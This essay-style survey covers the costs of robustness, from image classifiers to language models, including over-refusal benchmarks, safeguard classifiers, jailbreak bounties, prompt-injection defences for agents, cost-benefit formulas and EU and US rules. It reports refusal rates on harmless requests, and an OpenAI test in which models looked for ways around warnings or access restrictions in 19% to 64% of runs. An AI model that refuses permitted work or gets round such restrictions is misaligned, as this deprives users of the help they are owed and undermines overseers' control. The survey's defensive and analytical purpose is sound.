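The classifier that uses x₁ is right every time. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, its robust accuracy is 100%, compared with 95% for the classifier that uses x₂. But at a budget of 0.9, its robust accuracy falls to zero, because the usual measure counts a change of answer from +1 to −1 as an error even when the true label has changed too. The classifier that uses x₂ still scores 95%, since a change of 0.9 can't reverse the sign of x₂. A designer who trains for robustness at this budget will therefore get the classifier that uses x₂, which is little better than guessing in the wider world. Something similar may happen with handwritten digits. The number of bright pixels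 helps to identify an 8 in the standard dataset, and an attacker can't easily change it, but it is probably a poor guide to eights in general.

Part of this conflict follows from the definitions. If a network keeps its answer throughout a region that includes pictures with a different correct label, it must be wrong about those pictures. A smaller region avoids this but may leave the network vulnerable to larger changes that don't affect the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Adding random noise can change the photograph by the same ℓ2 distance as replacing the bird with a pineapple, but only the replacement changes the correct label. They also prove that finding a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone with such a distance could label each picture by its nearest example.

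To see how often this matters, the researchers altered handwritten digits within fixed budgets, both automatically and by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results. One network had a certificate of robustness for 87% of test pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, or 102 steps of brightness per pixel. The certificate was mathematically correct, but many of the answers it guaranteed were wrong. On 100 automatically altered digits within that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

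A budget of 0.4 is unusually large, and most budgets for photographs are much smaller. But even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network. The definitions don't explain this result, because these networks weren't guaranteed to be stable against changes as large as those in the test. Tramèr and colleagues also tried slightly rotating and shifting the digits during training. This made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

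## What robustness costs in language models

The main drawback of making an image classifier robust is that it mislabels more ordinary images. A language model doesn't choose from a fixed set of labels, so robustness can make it worse in other ways. The model may refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, or leave tasks unfinished. It may also answer more slowly and need more computing power. Rando and colleagues point out that such losses are hard to measure, because people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks and no single test covers them all.

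### How often models refuse harmless requests

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) measures over-refusal with safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). *OR-Bench* (2024) is a much larger test of the same kind, with 80,000 prompts and results for 32 models. It also includes toxic prompts that a model should refuse, since otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. On the full set, the benchmark counts refusals by searching for typical phrases. This method takes little compute, and its results were within 2.4% of GPT-4's judgments on samples from two models.

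Companies now publish similar figures for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, covers both harmful requests and harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Its table compares each model on its own with the same model on Claude.ai, where the system prompt (a standing set of instructions) includes safety advice.

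| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Same, on Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Same, on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. However, a safer model doesn't always refuse more harmless requests than a less safe one. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 handled more harmful requests safely than Sonnet 5 did and refused less than a quarter as many harmless ones. OpenAI claims a similar improvement on both measures for GPT-6 Astra over its earlier models.

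Tests of coding agents show the conflict more clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model compared, but also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious security requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

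The rates in the table leave out the separate filters that Anthropic uses in its products. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Fable 5's filters sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure seems to include justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on mistaken ones. Mistaken blocks could still be far more common than the table suggests.

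### Choosing a threshold

These filters are safeguard classifiers, models that give each request a danger score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless requests form a bell-shaped curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful requests form the same curve centred on 3. A company receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The last row of the table is for a better classifier, which gives harmful requests an average score of 4.

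| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 841 | 22,700 |
| Original | 1 | 977 | 158,500 |
| Better | 2 | 977 | 22,700 |

Lowering the original classifier's threshold from 2 to 1 catches 136 more harmful requests but blocks about 136,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 for each extra harmful request caught. The better classifier catches just as many harmful requests without blocking any more harmless ones.

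Jailbreaks make the choice harder. If attackers learn to disguise their requests so that the average score falls from 3 to 2, the original classifier catches only half of them at a threshold of 2. To catch 841 again, the company has to lower the threshold to 1. Robustness therefore requires 136,000 additional refusals, which the company could have avoided if nobody had disguised their requests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

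Anthropic's researchers wanted a filter that could stop *universal* jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not. A language model wrote questions and answers of each kind. The researchers translated and reworded them, added jailbreaks, and used the results to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through.

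They designed their first version mainly for protection. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by the researchers' estimate. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

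The researchers built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. On one set of real conversations, for instance, refusals could rise by no more than half a percentage point. This version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

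Readers can easily combine these results into a stronger claim than they support. People spent 3,000 hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, but the evidence for the version that refused less comes from automated tests. The 0.38-point increase represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It was measured on a classifier that covered only chemical weapons, and it was more noticeable for chemistry questions. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the broader constitution, the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

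### A cheaper successor

The classifier that checked answers had no access to the question, and attackers learned to exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question. This increased the filter's compute by 50%, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

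Their final version works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of values the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs almost no compute compared with running a separate model. If the sum is high, the second stage, an exchange classifier, examines the conversation. The system blocks the conversation only if an average of the two scores, weighted roughly equally, is high enough. The first stage can therefore have a low threshold without causing many refusals. In a month of ordinary traffic, it sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second.

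| System | Computing cost of the filter (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the old pair still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the final version would add less than 1%.

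The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the rate in the third row, we would expect fewer than two serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding one doesn't show that the final version is more robust. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But the old pair refused only 0.073% in the new comparison, so most of that improvement must have another cause, such as different thresholds or different traffic.

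All of these systems can be beaten. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The methods that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. When the researchers applied two methods of the kind that had worked against the old pair, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

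### Agents and unfinished tasks

Defences against prompt injection often leave an agent unable to complete some tasks. One defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training of this kind against an automated attacker. The training raised the share of indirect injections the model resisted in internal tests from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI says the method preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks.

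Even at 99.79%, about one attack in 480 succeeds, and attackers can try repeatedly. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic ran itself.

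The other approach is to restrict what outside text can do, so that security depends less on whether the model recognizes an attack. In CaMeL, for example, the system plans its actions from the user's request alone. Text it reads later can supply information, such as an address, but can't add new actions. DRIFT limits the agent in a similar way.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested both designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out everyday tasks and some of the data they read contains injections. Without a defence, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and 50.4% of a standard set of attacks succeeded. One design reduced the attack success rate to 0.3%, but task completion without attacks fell to 28.1%. Even under attack, the undefended agent completed more of its users' tasks than the defended one (40.1%, compared with 30.8%). The design's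 benefit was therefore preventing the harm that successful attacks would have caused.

The loss in task completion varies a lot between combinations of model and design. GPT-4o mini completed 26.3% of tasks under one design, where no attack succeeded, and 59.6% under the other, where 6.4% of the standard attacks succeeded.

Some tasks are lost because a strict design can't allow them. If a user asks an agent to open a shared to-do list and carry out whatever is on it, the agent has to take instructions from outside text, which the design forbids. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most can't support tasks of this kind, where the right action depends on what the agent reads. It also found that 33 require extra computation and four require replacing the underlying language model.

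A person could approve such actions one by one, but the agent would then no longer work automatically, and the survey questions whether users would be willing and able to review each action. OpenAI's tests suggest that the benefit of requiring approval depends on the model. In office tasks designed to cause mistakes, asking for approval before important actions reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Most of these mistakes were the models' own and not the result of an attack, so approval might help more or less against prompt injection.

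### Computation spent on reasoning and monitoring

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which takes time and computing power. OpenAI says this helps its models follow safety rules and resist attempts to get around them. But long reasoning isn't enough by itself. OpenAI tested whether its models would respect a warning or access restriction that stood in the way of a task. With reasoning set to the maximum for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The difference must come from something other than the reasoning setting, probably their training. Nobody was trying to deceive the models in this test, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks.

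Companies also use computation to check what their models do. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's use of tools outside the company for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, and says this has a "significant compute cost". Anthropic has a cheaper method, in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm just after replying. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 this method finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

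Claude's assessment doesn't block anything, so a false alarm doesn't prevent the user from getting an answer. It may reduce the user's privacy, because Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for investigation. The assessment also comes too late to stop a harmful answer, so Anthropic still relies on filters that work in real time.

### Who bears the cost

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for people whose work resembles misuse. A chemist might trigger a weapons filter several times a day, while someone planning a birthday party probably never will. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them had the same refusal rate on general conversations.

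Security researchers have a similar problem, because finding a flaw is the first step to both repairing and exploiting it. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which a program's developers normally have. It blocks the same work on compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version, though it accepts that some people have legitimate reasons to do this work. The company chose a wide safety margin because the model is so capable in this area. As a result, the filters block less defensive coding than Fable 5's did but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

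A blocked request usually goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. This is less of a loss to users than a refusal, but Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like the older model on security tasks. Defenders therefore benefit little from the new model's abilities in their own field.

Anthropic's response is tiered access. It offers the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser filters, to people and organizations it has vetted. At release, life scientists could get access through a verification programme, but security researchers had to wait for theirs. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic kept the two tiers for the next version, and that they still differ mainly in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also trains Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as possibly high-risk.

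In the earlier example, tiered access means using a different threshold for each group. If vetted users send very few harmful requests, a high threshold spares them many refusals and lets little harm through. But the company must be able to tell the groups apart. A student or an independent researcher may find it harder than a large laboratory to prove a legitimate purpose, and someone flagged by mistake will get more refusals than before. Vetted accounts would also be worth stealing, so the looser tier needs good account security as well as careful vetting.

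## When robustness is worth its price

Anyone who values robustness only as a means has to decide whether a particular system needs it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies don't need robust models yet, because attacks are unlikely or other safeguards work better. They base this partly on a simple comparison of expected costs, multiplying the cost of each kind of error by how often it happens.

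### The basic calculation

Suppose that a share p of all inputs come from attackers. An ordinary model has accuracy A on the other inputs and gets every attacked input wrong. A robust model is less accurate by z, but attacks have no effect on it, so its accuracy is A − z on every input. An error costs cₙ on an ordinary input and cₐ on an attacked one. The two models cost the same when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

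The left side is the cost of the ordinary model's errors. Cancelling what the two sides share leaves

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n(1-p)\,z,$$

where the left side is now what the robust model saves on attacked inputs and the right side is what it loses on ordinary ones. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = Ap. (The second equation in the published paper appears to be missing a factor of z, but the result follows from the first.)

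In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. Out of 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model misclassifies 495 of the 9,900 unattacked ones and all 100 attacked ones, a total of 595 errors. A model that is 94.05% accurate on all inputs, attacked or not, makes the same number. Robust image classifiers have usually lost several points of accuracy, so most would fall below this threshold.

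Raff and colleagues accept that the assumption of equal costs is often unrealistic. If a lender's model approves a loan by mistake, an honest borrower may return the money or a court may recover it, but an attacker may already have moved it abroad. If an error on an attacked input costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, then by the same equation the robust model is worth using even if its accuracy falls to 86.3%.

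They also add the extra cost of building the robust model. If D is that cost per input and every error costs c, the robust model pays for itself when c is at least D/(Ap − z). Suppose the robust model in the example is 94.5% accurate and so makes 45 fewer errors per 10,000 inputs. If it costs an extra $100,000 and handles a million inputs before the company replaces it, it pays for itself only if an error costs at least $22. If z is greater than Ap, the robust model makes more errors, and no cost per error can justify it.

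Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That seems high for the standard method, since an update with seven attack steps takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary update, although the most robust networks have also needed far more data. They also say robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite. Ap grows with A because attacks do more damage to a model that would otherwise have been right.

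### Allowing for attacks that still succeed

No existing robust model is as accurate under attack as it is on ordinary inputs. A more general version of the calculation, which is not in their paper, gives the robust model a clean accuracy A′ and a separate robust accuracy R. Attacks on the ordinary model still always succeed, and an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary one. The break-even point is then

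$$(1-p)(A-A') = k\,p\,R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{A-A'}{(A-A') + kR}.$$

The first row of this table uses made-up accuracies, 99% for the ordinary model and 94% for the robust one. The other rows use the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 and Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. The 96.0% accuracy for the 2024 network with ordinary training is an assumption. The last three columns show what share of inputs must be attacks before the robust model is worth its loss of accuracy.

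| Robust model | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy | Break-even, k = 1 | Break-even, k = 10 | Break-even, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 5.0 points | 70% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 2017 | 7.9 points | 45.8% | 14.7% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2024 | 2.3 points | 73.7% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Seven years of progress cut the break-even share to about a fifth of what it was. The cost ratio matters even more, and it depends on the application rather than the model. The break-even shares may be too low, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If a better attack halved R in the first row, to 35%, the break-even share at equal costs would rise from 6.7% to 12.5%.

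Gilmer and colleagues give a similar figure for a published defence. They reproduce a chart by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow that compares an undefended classifier with two defended ones under a ten-step attack. One of the defences, ALP, was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This figure is close to the made-up example's 6.7% by coincidence, but it shows that the example is not extreme.

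The other defence in the chart was never the best choice, although it was more accurate than ALP on ordinary inputs and more robust than the undefended model. Made-up numbers show how a compromise between accuracy and robustness may never be the best choice, however common attacks are. Suppose three models have clean accuracies of 80%, 74% and 73%, and robust accuracies of 0%, 20% and 60%. The third overtakes the first when attacks reach 10.4% of inputs. The second doesn't overtake the first until 23.1%, when the third is already well ahead of both.

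### Where the calculation is weak

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers react to defences. If a defence made all of them give up, the break-even share in the first row would fall from 6.7% to 4.8%. They might instead keep trying. An attacker who needs only one success and can alter five different pictures has an 83% chance of beating a model with 70% robust accuracy, if the results are independent. Attackers can also switch to changes that the model wasn't trained to resist. Only attacks of the kind the model resists should count towards p, so for a model that withstands invisible changes, p should exclude phishing attempts that crop a logo.

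Attacks on the ordinary model may also fail. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, while those who knew everything about it succeeded 100% of the time. At 33%, the break-even share in the first row would be about 13% even if the robust model stopped every attack. But some of the recent attacks on commercial AI assistants succeeded much more often without access to the model.

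Few companies know p, the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest finding an upper limit by having people carefully relabel a random sample of the model's inputs, which shows how often the model is wrong. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, attacks can't be more common than errors. For example, if an audit finds that the 99% accurate model in the first row is wrong on 1% of its inputs, at most 1% of inputs are attacks. That rules out the robust model if all errors cost the same, since the break-even share is 6.7%. If errors caused by attacks cost ten times as much, the break-even share is only 0.7%, so the robust model could still be worth using. To learn more, the auditors would have to distinguish attacks from ordinary mistakes, which is hard when the changes to the inputs are invisible. They also can't find out whether someone will begin attacking next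 month.

The choice is hardest when attacks are rare but disastrous. When a successful attack does a million times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model in the first row is worth having if at least one input in 14 million is an attack. No practical audit could tell whether the true share is above or below that, so the decision depends on a guess. Expected harm may also be the wrong standard, because a company that a single attack would bankrupt can reasonably accept more everyday errors than the formula allows. But a robust model that still fails against 30% of attacks isn't enough protection against a disaster, so the designer also needs a way to limit the damage when the model fails.

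### Defences outside the model

A designer can also make attacks rarer without changing the model. In the first row, 100 of the 10,000 inputs are attacks, and each error on an attacked input costs 10 units. The ordinary model's errors cost 1,099 units and the robust model's cost 894. If an outside safeguard stopped 90 of the 100 attacks, the ordinary model's errors would cost only 199. Using the robust model as well would raise the total to 624, because its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs would cost more than it saved on the few remaining attacks. The safeguard would have its own costs, but in this example they could reach 695 units before the robust model alone became the better choice.

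Raff and colleagues recommend several such safeguards. A company can require users to register with a credit card or a hardware key, which makes repeated attempts costly and traceable. It can add hand-written rules that are hard to get round. It can retrain the model every few months, so that an attack may stop working before the attacker has gained enough to justify the effort. It can also look for odd behaviour. For example, a customer of a translation service who seems to live in France but requests many language pairs, none of which includes French, may be trying to copy the model.

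One proposed defense against attackers who tamper with training data is to attach a cryptographic signature to each picture and its label together. Changing either one later would invalidate the signature. This protects data the company already holds, but not data altered before it arrives.

These safeguards make a system less convenient, and some work only for services that control who uses them. A service can require a credit card from its users, but not from someone who puts stickers on a stop sign or writes a web page that an AI agent might read. Retraining may not stop an attack either, because attacks made for one network often work on others.

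### A tax fraud and a malware detector

Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to eight published cases. In one, a government tax office in China used face recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters stole other people's photographs, turned them into moving deepfakes that seemed to respond to the system's checks, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think the office should have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key. Robustness to small changes would probably have helped little, because the deepfakes showed the faces of the people being impersonated. The system may well have matched those faces correctly, but it failed to detect that the people weren't there.

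The other case is Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning, along with a list of approved files to avoid blocking harmless programs. Outsiders who studied the product could find text that the list relied on, and adding this text to malware made the detector treat the malware as safe. Antivirus companies have to install their software on customers' computers, so they can't stop attackers from examining it and testing attacks in private. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies.

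A malware detector needs to resist the changes that attackers make, rather than small changes in every feature. Raff and colleagues cite research on monotonic detectors, whose danger score never falls when someone adds content to a file, so an attacker can't hide malware by adding harmless text. Such a detector is probably somewhat less accurate because it can't treat harmless features as evidence that a program is safe, but it addresses a tactic that attackers really use.

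### Who needs robust models

Raff and colleagues think robustness should be a priority for governments, which face hostile states with the resources to try many methods at once, and for banks, where a successful attack pays well. They say the same of companies whose models are built into many customers' products, because one weakness could affect all of them. Robust models are also useful after a data breach, when attackers may know enough about a model to design attacks offline.

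They advise these organizations to first list the models they use and the plausible attacks on each, then make the riskiest models robust and reduce the remaining risks in other ways. Other companies should at least plan for robustness in the long term. Attackers have easier methods now, but as ordinary security improves, fooling the model may become the easiest attack.

Their evidence for the advice to wait is limited. They assigned the likelihood of each kind of attack by judgement. Most of their eight cases came from researchers or people reporting a flaw, so the cases are little help in estimating how many criminals go unnoticed. They also limit the advice to deployed systems, because they think research on attacks and defences would have scientific value even if nobody attacked a real model.

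### Recovering quickly from new attacks

A model that resists one kind of attack may have little defence against another. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, cite a test of defences against a wide range of attacks. The best defence had a robust accuracy of only 3.3% under the attack most effective against it. They propose that researchers also aim for *resilience*, the ability to update a model quickly after someone invents a new attack.

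Their definition sets four conditions. The model must keep its error below a limit δₖ on attacks it has already encountered, and it must stay accurate on ordinary inputs. When a new attack appears, its error may rise, but only to a looser limit δᵤ. An update must then bring the error on that attack below δₖ within a short time Δt. Ordinary robustness is the same requirement applied at a single moment.

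How much this helps depends on how often new attacks appear. Suppose a system receives 100 attacks a day. A fixed robust model fails on 30 of them every day. When a new attack appears, a resilient model fails on 90 a day for two days, then on five a day after an update. The resilient model has fewer total failures after about a week, so it is better if new attacks appear once a month but worse if they appear every three days.

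Resilience works well for spam filters, where each failure does little harm and the defender sees many examples. It helps much less against an attack that needs to work only once. An update must also cover more than the exact attack that prompted it. After the Go program KataGo was trained against the ring attack, researchers kept finding new variants that beat it.

### What European law requires

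The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and medical devices among them. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime.

The Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. It uses "robustness" mainly for the ability to cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and systems must be "as resilient as possible" to these, for instance by having backups. Systems must also be resilient to outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, but the technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and they must include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Those measures include detecting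 and responding to attacks as well as preventing them, which leaves room for the safeguards outside the model that Raff and colleagues recommend.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget and no minimum robust accuracy. Companies must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't expressly require them to state its accuracy under attack. A buyer comparing two products might therefore see that one is more accurate but not that it is easier to fool. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually fill this gap. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

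None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 15, but a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements.

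The AI Act therefore treats protection against adversarial examples as a requirement that should be proportionate to risk, not as an end in itself. It separately bans some practices outright, such as building face databases through untargeted scraping. These bans partly address the worry that security requirements protect harmful systems, though police systems that the Act permits will still have to be secure.

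### Official guidance in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view. Its main document on the subject, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks and defences and contains guidelines that NIST describes as voluntary. In slides from 2025, Vassilev states that nobody can maximize every desirable property of an AI system at once, such as both accuracy and adversarial robustness, and that organizations must accept trade-offs and set priorities according to the system and its use.

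This is sound advice for choosing among today's models, but the theorems don't support it as a general claim about what is possible. They show that accuracy and robustness must conflict on some kinds of data but not on all of them. The advice also leaves the hardest decision to the organization, which may count only its own losses.

Counting everyone's losses can weaken the case for robustness as well as strengthen it. An insurer that checks diagnoses of skin cancer may lose more money from a successful fraud than from an ordinary error, but an ordinary error may mean that a patient's cancer is missed. If we judge that an ordinary error does ten times as much harm as a fraud, k is 0.1, and the robust model in the first row of the table is worth having only if at least about 42% of the photographs come from fraudsters.
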